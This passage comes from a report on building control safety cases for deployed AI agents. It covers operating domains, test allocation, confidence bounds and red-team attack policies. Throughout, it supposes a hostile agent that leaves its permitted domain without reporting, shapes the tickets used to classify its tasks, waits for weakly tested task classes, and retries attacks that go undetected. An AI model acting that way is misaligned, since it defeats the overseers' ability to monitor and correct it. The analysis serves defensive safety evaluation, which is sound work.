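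To check coverage in this way, a manufacturer lists every combination of the attributes. For example, four road types, three kinds of weather, and day or night give 24 combinations. The manufacturer sets a target for each combination, assigns each test scenario to one, and checks which have no scenarios. An agent's developer can do the same. Ten task classes, work in or out of office hours, and tasks assigned by a person or by another system give 40 combinations. A red team that works only in office hours, on tasks that people assigned, covers ten of the 40.

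The UN working group has also discussed what should happen when a vehicle starts operating in a new area. Under guidance that GlobalAutoRegs lists as a proposal, the ODD might not need to change if the new area falls within it and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer must amend the safety case if the traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to comply with. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), adds traffic density and new types of moving objects to the things to check. The wording is unsettled, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a taxonomy for describing the ODD among the topics that the first versions of the regulations don't address. So even in driving, regulators have adopted the idea of a stated domain before agreeing on the vocabulary for it.

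The analogy fails when a developer has to decide which gaps in testing matter. Whether it snows doesn't depend on whether a manufacturer tested in snow, so the manufacturer can weight each condition by how often it occurs. An agent's developer can't discount a rare gap this way, because a hostile agent can wait for it.

An automated car also helps to monitor whether it is within its ODD. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, cites a traffic rule under which the system must ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they soon won't. An untrusted agent can't be relied on to do this, because a hostile one could leave its ODD without reporting it. Something the developer trusts, preferably the access controls, has to detect the exit instead. Recommendations on GlobalAutoRegs call for a vehicle's data recorder to log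 each exit from the ODD and the fallback that followed. A company can log an agent's exits in the same way, as long as the agent can't edit the log.

Finally, an agent may well write the tickets and summaries that people use to classify its tasks, whereas a car can't change how a road is classified. It is safer to classify tasks by the permissions they need, since the company can set those without relying on the agent's account of the work.

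### Narrowing the domain or widening the tests

When DeepMind's reviewers found that the top-level claim was broader than the evidence, they recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the rest. Similarly, a developer whose tests don't cover the whole domain can either approve only the classes it has tested or extend the tests.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe eliminating hazards as the first line of defence in risk management, followed by reducing the risk from those that remain. This favours narrowing the range of tasks, because an agent that never receives access management tasks, and has no permissions for them, has no opportunity to attack there. The company then doesn't need to know how good its attack policies are at that kind of work.

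How much the company loses by withholding a class of tasks from the agent depends mostly on how many tasks the class contains. If an access management task takes a member of staff 20 minutes, the 5,000 tasks in the running example take about 1,700 hours, or slightly less than two full-time people for six months. At the same rate, the 300,000 code changes would take 100,000 hours, or about a hundred people for six months. The company can have staff handle access management, but if it withheld code changes there would be little reason to have the agent. Rare classes also have the fewest past tasks to build tests from, so withholding them avoids some of the hardest testing. However, a rare class can still be important to the company. Incident diagnosis makes up only 4% of the tasks, but faster repairs may be the main reason the company wants the agent.

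Routing the excluded tasks to a weaker model works as a compromise if that model could not do serious harm on those tasks even without safeguards. The developer must argue this inability claim for the specific class of tasks and permissions, because a model that is harmless as a documentation assistant may be able to do serious harm with administrator rights. If the developer can't make the argument, both models need control safety cases. A weaker model may also make more honest mistakes.

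How the company enforces the limit matters more than the wording. Suppose a filter reads each request and diverts 98% of access management tasks. The agent still receives the other 2%, which is 100 tasks over six months. If the agent has the permissions to carry them out, the filter barely reduces the risk, because a hostile agent needs only one such task and its chance of success on that task is still 20%. If the agent's account lacks the permissions, the 100 misdirected tasks fail, and the company can count them.

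On balance, a closed list is the better default. The agent gets only the approved classes of task, and the company adds a new class once it has the tests for it. A mistake in a closed list usually shows up as a refused task and an annoyed user. With an open list, a mistake may go unnoticed, because the agent does the work and nobody realises that no test covered it. However, annoyed users look for ways around a closed list.

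### A class that arrives late and a class that users drift into

Suppose the company's original plan had nine task classes, and it keeps access management in the domain and tests it because its IT staff can't absorb the extra work. Six weeks before release, when the red team has finished its test tasks, the infrastructure team asks to add data migration and backup, with 10,000 tasks.

The tests for cloud configuration don't cover the new class, data migration, though someone will probably argue that they do because both are infrastructure work. The proposed UN guidance suggests asking whether the new work differs in any respect that the existing safety case relies on. Data migration gives the agent bulk copies of stored data, which no other class does, and a single approved action may move millions of records. This is closer to driving under different traffic laws than to driving down a new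 street in the same city, so the company should amend the safety case and have the red team build new tests. The existing class would have covered a request for a dozen more code repositories with the same permissions and the same human check before merging.

The company can release the agent without delay for the other nine classes, which contain 990,000 of the million tasks. It can leave the migration permissions switched off and add the tenth class when the tests are ready.

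Drift is harder to notice because nobody requests it. Barrett and colleagues describe a common pattern in which teams first use AI for low-risk work such as code review or documentation, then give it more autonomy and check it less as its record of good work grows. They consider this highly plausible wherever oversight is not robust. The pattern doesn't require a misaligned model, but such a model would benefit from it, because good behaviour leads teams to give it wider permissions.

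In the running example, drift might begin with incident diagnosis. At two in the morning, an engineer asks the agent why a service is down, and the agent finds that an account has lost a permission. The engineer gives the agent temporary administrator access and tells it to fix the problem. This works well, and colleagues start to do the same. If 3% of incident tasks end this way, there would be about 200 such cases a month, compared with the roughly 830 access management tasks the company planned for.

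The larger volume is a smaller problem than the lack of prior approval. In access management, a person approves each change before it takes effect. During an incident, a person reads only the actions that the monitor flags, up to an hour later. The new tasks therefore combine the opportunities of class 10 with the safeguards of class 7. The red team tested access changes with prior approval and incidents without administrator access, so neither set of results covers access changes during incidents.

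The company can find these tasks by searching its access records for incident sessions that used an administrator permission, without relying on how anyone labelled them. It should then treat them as a late class and have the on-call engineer make the changes until the red team has tested them. At five minutes each, 200 changes a month would take the engineers about 17 hours.

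## Choosing test tasks and working out what the results bound

Once a company has listed its task classes, it has to decide how many test tasks to take from each, and that choice limits what it can later claim. Software engineers have the same problem with any program too large to test exhaustively. They start from an operational profile, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes as a numerical account of how people will use a system. The task volumes in the running example, from 300,000 code changes down to 5,000 access management tasks, are such a profile.

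### A clean result on 1,000 tasks

Suppose the red team draws 1,000 tasks at random from the profile, runs its attack policy once on each, and never succeeds. Let *p* be the attack success rate over all the tasks in the profile. If the draws are independent, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a small probability α:

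$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 1,000 tests and no successful attacks, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows the attack to work on about 3,000 tasks in a million. If one attempt succeeds, the bound rises to 0.47%, and if two succeed, it rises to 0.63%. These figures apply to the red team's attack policy, and extending them to the real agent takes a separate argument.

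Reducing the 3,000 to one would take three million clean tests, three times the size of the deployment. Butler and Finelli make the same point about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Tests can support more modest claims. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the protection software fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

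Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure has a *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. Its chance of lasting another *t*<sub>0</sub> hours is therefore 50%. If we count red-team attempts instead of hours, a system that has withstood all 1,000 attempts so far has about a 0.1% chance of withstanding all of the next million.

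The calculation also assumes that the judge scoring the tests recognises every success. If the judge misses one in three, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then matter more than the number of tests. They also explained that the lowest failure rate anyone can validate depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and is not fixed for all software, as their earlier work is commonly read to claim.

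Retesting after repairs can also produce a clean result by luck. When an attack succeeds, the developer fixes the safeguards and tests again, perhaps several times. Suppose the true attack success rate is 0.3% and the repairs don't lower it. Each run of 1,000 tests still has a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks, so a developer willing to try ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one such run.

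*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for developers who make repairs and check results while testing. It bounds the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure the testers haven't seen. A developer can count a failure as new if existing repairs would not have dealt with it. The bound holds whenever the developer chooses to stop, even if it stops because the bound looks good. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the bound was tighter than a standard estimate that doesn't account for repeated looks at the results. The method assumes that failures the developer has dealt with do not return, an assumption that a careless repair could violate. The probability it bounds is also an average over a fixed mix of tasks, and a hostile agent need not attack in proportion to that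 mix.

### Classes that get only a few tests

A random sample of 1,000 tasks is spread very unevenly over the classes. The table applies the formula to each of five classes, assuming no attack succeeds and each class gets its expected number of tests.

| Task class | Share of tasks | Tests | 95% upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 30% | 300 | 1.0% |
| Build and release | 5% | 50 | 5.8% |
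| Cloud configuration | 2.5% | 25 | 11% |
| Data migration and backup | 1% | 10 | 26% |
| Access management | 0.5% | 5 | 45% |

Although the sample bounds the overall rate at 0.3%, an attack could therefore still work on a quarter of data migration tasks, or on nearly half of access management tasks.

These class bounds all hold together at 95% confidence, provided the developer claims them only when every class comes out clean. If the true rate in any class were above its bound, that class would come out clean less than 5% of the time, and so would the whole sample. The joint 95% confidence no longer holds if the developer claims bounds for the clean classes after an attack has succeeded in another one. With ten classes, the developer would then need about 99.5% confidence in each to keep 95% overall, and the bound for data migration would rise from 26% to 41%.

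### Tests that share an environment

A red team usually builds a few test environments, each with its own code, permissions and monitor settings, and runs many tasks in each. If attacks work in one environment because its logs are incomplete, they will probably work on many of the tasks there, so the hundredth test adds much less information than the first.

To see how much less, suppose there are *J* environments with *m* tests in each, so *n* = *Jm*. Score each test 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The intra-class correlation ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same environment. Assume that scores from different environments are uncorrelated. The variance of the average score adds up *n* variances and *Jm*(*m* − 1) covariances, then divides by *n*²:

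$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + Jm(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Independent tests would give a variance of σ²/*n*, so the clustered tests are worth *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 100 tests in each of ten environments and ρ = 0.2, that is 1,000/20.8, or about 48. If no attack succeeds, the tests then bound the attack success rate at about 6%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give.

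The 6% is approximate because the chance of a clean result depends on more than the variance, but some simple cases come close to it. Suppose a quarter of all environments are weak, an attack in a weak one works a quarter of the time, and attacks in the others never work. The correlation is then 0.2 and the average success rate is 6.25%. About one time in twenty, ten environments chosen at random would include no weak ones, so the test would still come out clean.

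Running more tests in the same ten environments hardly helps, because they can never count as more than *J*/ρ = 50 independent tests. Spreading the same 1,000 tests over 100 environments makes them count as about 357 and lowers the bound to 0.8%. This penalty applies when the environments represent others that the red team did not build. If the deployment has only ten environments and the red team tests all of them, it can treat each as a separate class.

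A clean result can't be used to estimate ρ, because every score is zero. A red team can estimate ρ by running the attacks with some safeguards switched off and checking whether the successes cluster, although the pattern may change when the safeguards are back on. A similar problem arises in software reliability. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor should consider that a failure-free record may come from a system that is slightly worse than required and whose runs all turn out the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence, which seems better than defending a particular value of ρ.

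### An attacker who waits for the best opening

For ordinary software failures, an average over the usage profile is the right measure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, so a 0.3% rate over a million tasks gives 3,000. This works for unintentional mistakes, but not for a hostile agent that can wait for a weak class of tasks.

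Let *w*<sub>k</sub> be the share of tasks in class *k*, and *p*<sub>k</sub> the attack success rate there. An agent that attacks on a task picked at random succeeds with probability

$$R_{\text{random}} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

An agent that can recognise the classes, and knows which is weakest, succeeds with probability

$$R_{\text{waiting}} = \max_k\, p_k$$

Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time on 99% of tasks and 20% of the time on the other 1%, the weak tasks. The average success rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. An agent that waits for a weak task succeeds 20% of the time, nearly seventy times as often. It won't have to wait long, because a million tasks include 10,000 weak ones. This deployment would also pass a test of 1,000 random tasks about one time in twenty.

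Imperfect recognition reduces the agent's advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent correctly picks out 90% of the weak tasks and mistakes 5% of the others for weak ones. It would then regard 58,500 tasks as weak, of which 9,000 really are, and an attack on one of those 58,500 would succeed about 3.2% of the time. If it mistook only 1% of the others, the figure would be 9.6%. Where a class consists of tasks with particular permissions, the agent can easily recognise it by seeing which tools it has. Openings inside a class are harder to recognise, as they may depend on things like how busy the reviewers are.

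As in the dataset example, the agent can try again after a failed attempt that nobody notices. If it succeeds in 20% of attempts in the weak class, its chance of eventually succeeding is 20% when the defenders catch every failure, but 33% when they catch only half. The red team should therefore record whether each failed attempt was caught. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a comparable gap in vehicle logs, which record that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who tried to use such logs conservatively could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

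*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the quantity that a waiting agent exploits, although it studies queries to chat models, not hostile agents. It distinguishes between the highest probability of bad behaviour on any one query, the share of queries whose probability is above some threshold, and the chance that at least one response in a batch is bad. In the two-class example, the highest probability would be 20%, 1% of queries would be above a threshold of 10%, and a batch of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of including a bad response.

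Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of bad behaviour for each query in a small test set. They then fit a line to the ten highest estimates, on a transformed scale, and extend it to forecast the highest probability for any query in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low about a third of the time.

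A red team could do the same by running its attack many times on each test task, which would teach it much more about the most vulnerable tasks than one attempt per task could. But a factor of ten is the difference between 2% and 20%. The method also assumes that test and deployment tasks come from the same distribution, and that the tail of the sample resembles the tail of the deployment. A sample of 100 tasks from the running example has a 61% chance of containing no access management tasks, in which case the ten most vulnerable tasks in the sample might reveal nothing about what happens on access management tasks.

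### When the test mix differs from the real mix

Even a careful developer's test tasks will not match the deployment exactly, because the profile is a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Two inequalities bound the effect of a mismatch if the success rate on each type of task stays the same and only the mix of tasks changes.

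Let *P*(*x*) be the share of tests that use task type *x*, let *Q*(*x*) be its share of real tasks, and let *r*(*x*) be the attack success rate on it. The average rates are *R*<sub>P</sub> = Σ *P*(*x*)*r*(*x*) in the tests and *R*<sub>Q</sub> = Σ *Q*(*x*)*r*(*x*) in the deployment. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_x [Q(x)-P(x)]\,r(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} [Q(x)-P(x)] = d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

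The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms can only increase the sum, and *r*(*x*) is at most 1. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the share of tests that would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

This additive bound is always valid but nearly useless for rare events. If the tests leave out 2% of the real tasks and match the rest in proportion, the distance is 0.02. A test result of 0.3% then gives a bound of 2.3%, and more tests on the other 98% can't bring it below 2%.

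Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a similar bound for a classifier trained on one kind of data and used on another. Their bound uses twice the total variation distance, while Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a form with the distance itself. The theorem has a further term for inputs whose correct label differs between the two settings. In a control case, that term would cover tasks that are easier to attack in deployment than in the test, perhaps because the reviewers are tired. This error can remain even if the developer matches the mix of tasks perfectly.

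Ben-David and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. They replace it with a measure of how well a classifier from a limited family can tell the two sets of data apart. To use that measure, a developer would have to assume that the same family can describe where attacks succeed. Even then, the allowance for sampling error is large. For a linear classifier using nine features, with 10,000 tasks from each set, it adds about 20 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. Getting it below 0.1 points would take hundreds of millions of tasks. The theory suits classifiers with error rates of several per cent or more, but control cases usually concern much smaller rates.

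The other inequality multiplies instead of adding:

$$R_Q = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,r(x) \;\le\; W R_P, \qquad W = \max_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is called the density ratio. If no type of task is more than twice as common in the deployment as in the tests, *W* is at most 2, and a test rate of 0.3% gives a bound of 0.6% on the deployment rate. This bound stays small when the test rate is small, which makes it much more useful than the additive bound.

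Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out a version for clean tests on nuclear protection software. With *n*<sub>k</sub> tests in class *k*, the probability of a clean result is at most exp(−Σ *n*<sub>k</sub>*p*<sub>k</sub>). At confidence 1 − α, the sum Σ *n*<sub>k</sub>*p*<sub>k</sub> is therefore at most ln(1/α), and

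$$\sum_k w_k p_k = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{n_k}\,(n_k p_k) \;\le\; \max_k\!\left(\frac{w_k}{n_k}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

In their example, 3,000 tests with no failures across five classes give a bound of 0.1%, but one class received only six of the tests. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the true bound rises to 4%, while this simple formula gives 5.1%. Adding 300 tests to that class, which increases the total by a tenth, would have kept the bound at about 0.2%.

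In the running example, the danger is that the work drifts into access management. Suppose the red team ran 1,000 tests in proportion to the planned work, including five on access management, which then grows from 0.5% to 2% of the work. By the formula, the bound on the average rises from 0.3% to 1.2% (0.02/5 × 3), even though the agent and its safeguards haven't changed.

If the red team never tested a class, *n*<sub>k</sub> is zero and the bound is infinite. The developer can only assume that every attack in that class would succeed and add the class's whole share to the average, which adds the same 2 points as the additive bound. The developer has no bound against an agent that waits for the untested class before attacking.

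A waiting agent is an extreme case of this mismatch because it chooses how to distribute its attacks across task classes. If it attacks only in data migration, that class goes from 1% of the tests to 100% of the attacks, so *W* is 100. Multiplying 0.3% by 100 gives 30%, close to the 26% that the ten tests in that class gave directly. According to *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), the best test allocation for one profile may do badly under another, so testers who are unsure of the profile should prefer an allocation that does tolerably under all of them. A developer facing a hostile agent has a stronger reason to do this, since the agent can choose the profile that suits it best.

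### Reweighting the results by class

The red team doesn't have to sample in proportion to the profile to estimate the average. It can test as many tasks as it likes in each class and reweight the results afterwards. If *s*<sub>k</sub> attacks succeed in *n*<sub>k</sub> tests, the estimate is

$$\hat R_Q = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose it runs 100 tests in each of the ten classes and gets 20 successes in access management and none elsewhere. The raw success rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but access management is only 0.5% of the work, so the reweighted estimate is 0.005 × 20%, or 0.1%. The reweighted estimate is better for an agent that attacks at random, but the relevant estimate for an agent that waits for an access management task is still 20%. A safety case that reported only the reweighted average would leave that out.

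Reweighting also reduces precision. If all 1,000 tests had been clean, the 100 tests on code changes would have bounded the rate for that class at no lower than 3%. Since code changes make up 30% of the work, the bound on the average would have been 0.9%, three times the bound from a proportional sample.

The main requirement, which statisticians call overlap, is that every kind of task that occurs in the deployment must also occur in the tests. Weighting can make five tests count for more, but it can't make up for having no tests. Overlap has to hold for every condition that affects whether attacks succeed, not just for each class of task. For example, if all the tests on incident diagnosis took place in office hours, their results can't be weighted to estimate what happens at night.

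The success rate within each class must also be the same in testing and in deployment. Suppose attacks on incident tasks succeed 0.5% of the time in office hours and 4% at night, when reviewers respond slowly, and that 30% of real incidents happen at night. The true rate is then 1.55%, but tests run only in office hours will give 0.5% however the developer weights them. If the red team had run some tests at night, it could have split the class by time of day and weighted the two parts separately. Causal inference researchers study which results carry over to a new setting, and what else someone has to measure there to adjust for the differences, under the name "transportability". These methods can't adjust for a difference that nobody recorded, which is one reason to compare predictions with measurements later.

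### Dividing a fixed test budget

A developer can use its tests for random sampling, which supports a bound, or for deliberate search, in which the red team picks the tasks where it expects attacks to work. The value of search depends on how well the red team picks. Suppose 1% of the tasks in a class are weak and an attack on a weak task succeeds 20% of the time. With 200 random tests, the red team has a 33% chance of at least one successful attack on a weak task. If weak tasks are ten times as common among the red team's picks as in the whole class, the chance rises to 98%. If the red team picks badly and they are only half as common, it falls to 18%.

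Since nobody knows in advance which of these describes the red team, a clean search doesn't give a bound. Littlewood and Strigini similarly thought that stress testing software was more an aid to debugging than a way of measuring dependability. But a successful search is very informative, because it shows the developer a specific weakness to repair. The two kinds of test therefore need separate records, and only the random tests should go into the formulas.

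Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the number of random tests. They consider a developer that knows only the largest share each class might have. For a waiting agent that share is 100%, so to bound the attack success rate in a class at *u*<sub>k</sub>, the red team needs

$$n_k = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{u_k}$$

clean tests in it. At 95% confidence, that is about 300 tests for a bound of 1%, or 100 tests for a bound of 3%, regardless of how many tasks the class contains. The developer can then divide the budget as follows.

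1. Set a ceiling on the attack success rate for each class, according to how much harm one success could do.
2. Reserve enough random tests in each class to support its ceiling, with extra tests where several will share an environment.
3. If the reserved tests exceed the budget, keep some classes away from the agent. Thinner testing would leave those classes with ceilings that the results can't support.
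4. Spend what is left on search, mostly in the classes where a success would do the most harm, and do this first.
5. Repair what the search finds, stop changing the safeguards, and run the random tests on tasks that nobody has used before.

The search comes before the random tests because fixing the problems it finds changes the safeguards those tests measure. Suppose the company can run 3,000 attempts and considers the last five classes in the running example, from build and release to access management, high-stakes. It could set a ceiling of 1% for those and 3% for the other five, which takes 2,000 random tests and leaves 1,000 attempts for search. The table compares this plan with two simpler ones, assuming that the random tests find no failures.

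| Plan for 3,000 attempts | Attempts left for search | Bound on the average | Bound for code changes | Bound for access management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in proportion to volume | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Random, equal in all ten classes | 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |
| Random by stakes, plus search | 1,000 | 0.9% | 3% | 1% |

The proportional plan has the best average but by far the worst weak point, so it would suit a developer concerned only with accidents. The choice between the other two is closer. The third plan has a looser bound on code changes but allows 200 search attempts in each high-stakes class, which is probably a good trade if the red team is skilled. The equal plan is safer if the red team is inexperienced, or if a bad code change could do as much harm as a bad access change.

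The 1% bound for access management assumes the tests are independent. If the 300 tests ran in ten environments that represent many others, with a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same environment, they would be equivalent to about 44 independent tests, and the bound would be nearly 7%. Getting back to 1% would take 540 tests, five in each of 108 environments. A company that can't build that many environments should state the higher figure or not give the agent this class of task.

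Before the random tests begin, the developer should also decide what it will do if an attack succeeds. One option is to divide the 5% error allowance in advance, with half for the first run, a quarter for the second, and so on. Establishing a ceiling of 1% then takes 369 clean tests in the first run, or 438 in the second if one is needed. This is more than the 300 tests needed if only a single run is allowed, but it prevents the developer from repeating runs until one is clean by luck.

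## Showing that the tested attack policies stand for those possible in deployment

If the red team's attack policy fails in all 300 random tests in access management, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the policy succeeds on at most 1% of such tasks. That bound doesn't cover a more skilled attacker, which might succeed on 10% of the same tasks. The developer therefore needs a reason to think that the policies it tested represent the attacks a hostile model could carry out.

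A control safety case needs tested attack policies that are at least as effective as the best policy the deployed model could use. Calling the policies "representative" can leave this unclear, because the word can also mean that they are typical of what hostile models would do.

### Typical attacks and effective attacks

Suppose 95% of hostile models would use a crude method that succeeds 0.2% of the time, and the other 5% would use a better one that succeeds 15% of the time. Attack policies mixed in those proportions would succeed 0.94% of the time on average. That average might be useful to an insurer covering thousands of unrelated models, but the company in the running example is deploying only one. If that model would use the better method, the risk is 15% per attempt.

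To choose typical policies, the red team would also have to know what hostile models tend to do. Nobody has a sample of them to study, and a control case is meant to avoid guesses about a model's inclinations. The model's capabilities are easier to investigate, though still hard.

In the notation used earlier for the at-least-as-easy standard, the developer has to show that

$$\max_{a \in A}\, p(a, T_k) \ge p(m, T_k) \quad \text{for every task class } k$$

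where *A* is the set of policies the red team tested and *p*(*m*, *T*<sub>k</sub>) is the rate at which the deployed model *m* would succeed on the test tasks if it attacked. The best policy may differ from class to class. Strength in one class can't make up for weakness in another, because a hostile agent can choose where to attack.

### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack counts in favour of the safeguards only if it would probably have succeeded against weaker ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Kaur is concerned with harmful outputs from models, but the formula also works for safeguards. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds when the safeguards are inadequate, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it succeeds when they are adequate. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguards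 are inadequate by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If *q*<sub>1</sub> is 90% and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, the multiplier is one ninth. A reviewer who started at even odds would end up with a 10% credence that the safeguards were inadequate. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is only 20%, the same reviewer would end up at 47%, so the campaign would have provided almost no evidence. Kaur points out that an attack success rate alone can't distinguish a useful procedure from a useless one, because it leaves out *q*<sub>0</sub>.

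A developer can estimate *q*<sub>1</sub> by secretly planting weaknesses in the safeguards of a closed copy of the test environment and counting how often the red team finds them. Finding nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate as low as 61%, at which a failed campaign would only roughly halve the odds. The estimate is also probably too high, because the developer can plant only weaknesses it has thought of, and those it has overlooked are likely to be harder to find.

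### Evidence that the policies are strong enough

Building a new attack policy for each task class avoids assuming that an attacker's skill in one class carries over to another. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026), in *Simulated Control Evaluations*, ran one attacking model on 1,000 pairs of an ordinary task and a harmful goal, spread over ten software environments. The model reached the harmful goal 25.5% of the time, before counting whether a monitor would have caught it. The success rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points. The maximum possible with that average is about 44 points, which would occur if every pair either always succeeded or always failed. Success therefore depended much more on the task and the goal than on luck, and the attacker's average is a poor guide to its success in any one class. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of groups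 of AI agents, draws a similar conclusion about new deployments, which is that the red-team procedure carries over if someone reruns it there, but the numbers from a benchmark do not.

A newly written attack policy can still be weak if the red team rushed it. If the team spent forty days on code changes and two on access management, a low success rate in access management may only reflect the lack of time. The safety case should report the effort spent on each class alongside its success rate.

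Human experts can add ideas that an attacking model lacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. Automated methods find effective jailbreaks that people miss, but they also miss some strategies that people have discovered. A red team can measure what an expert contributes by running the attacking model alone and then with the expert's help. If the success rate rises from 1% to 4%, the safety case should use 4%, and a reviewer should ask what a second expert would add. If it doesn't rise, the model may already have been attacking as well as it could, or the expert may not know that kind of work.

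Experts also need a reason to try hard. Balesni and colleagues note that finding flaws can delay a release, so a red team that wants the release has an incentive to hold back. They suggest tying part of the red team's pay to the flaws it finds, choosing people who own no stock in the company, and including outside organisations. They regard how to set these incentives as an open problem.

The red team can also have advantages that the deployed model would lack. Balesni and colleagues list knowledge of the company's security protocols, tools such as a search engine, help from trusted AI models, and the chance to learn from failed attempts. These advantages might make up for any shortfall in skill. With 20 independent attempts at each task, a policy that succeeds 0.5% of the time would succeed at least once on 9.5% of tasks, so it could stand in for a model that succeeds 9.5% of the time on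 its first try. This works only if the attempts are independent. If the policy fails because it lacks some idea or skill, repeated attempts will fail for the same reason.

*GPT-Red* (2026) compares independent attempts against a defending model with a sequence in which the attacker sees what happened and refines its approach. Success rose with the number of attempts in both cases, but the attacker that could learn from earlier attempts needed fewer. A developer that relies on repeated attempts should therefore let the red team see why each one failed. It could also first give the red team every advantage, then remove them one at a time to find out which ones the attacks depend on. For example, if attacks succeed only when the red team knows the monitor's exact settings, the safety argument depends on keeping those settings secret.

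Tests on withheld classes check whether a policy has learned a general skill or only habits specific to its training tasks. The red team might develop a policy on nine classes, run it unchanged on incident diagnosis, and then build a second policy for incident diagnosis. If the first succeeds 1% of the time and the second 3%, the general policy understates the risk on unfamiliar work by at least a factor of three. If both succeed 1% of the time, either the skill carries over well or both policies are poor at incident diagnosis. Once the red team has seen the results for a class, that class is no longer withheld, so a developer that keeps reusing it is no longer testing generalisation.

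Finally, the developer might show that the success rate has stopped rising as the red team puts in more effort. However, a plot of success rate against hours can look almost flat while the rate is still rising. If every doubling of effort adds 0.3 points, going from 100 to 200 hours adds as much as going from 1,600 to 3,200, but the gain per hour falls to a sixteenth. The developer should therefore plot the success rate against doublings of effort.

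Even a true plateau shows only the limit of the attacker that was tested. *GPT-Red* reports that a model trained for red-teaming had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, with the same number of attempts. A plateau for the general-purpose model wouldn't have shown how far the trained one could get. A plateau is much more convincing evidence if the success rate stays level after the red team brings in a new expert and a stronger attacking model.

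### A grid of task classes and harms

A test can't measure what an attack policy is capable of if the task lacks the opportunity the policy needs. When Redwood Research sketched a control safety case, it found that the results depend heavily on which attacks the evaluators have in mind, because the tasks must contain the openings those attacks use. Olmo and colleagues paired each ordinary task with a harmful goal that overlapped with it. This favours the attacker, as a bound should, but it also means that the 25.5% success rate doesn't apply to every harmful goal on every task.

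A single success rate for each class therefore does not show which harms the red team attempted. A grid of task classes against types of harm does. The grid below counts the successful attacks in invented results for half of the running example. There were 100 attempts in each ordinary class and 300 in each high-stakes class.

| Task class | Data leaves the company | Live systems fail | Software or records are corrupted | Agent gains extra access |
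|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Data analysis | 0 of 100 | Empty: works on a separate copy | Empty: read access only | Not tested |
| Build and release | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
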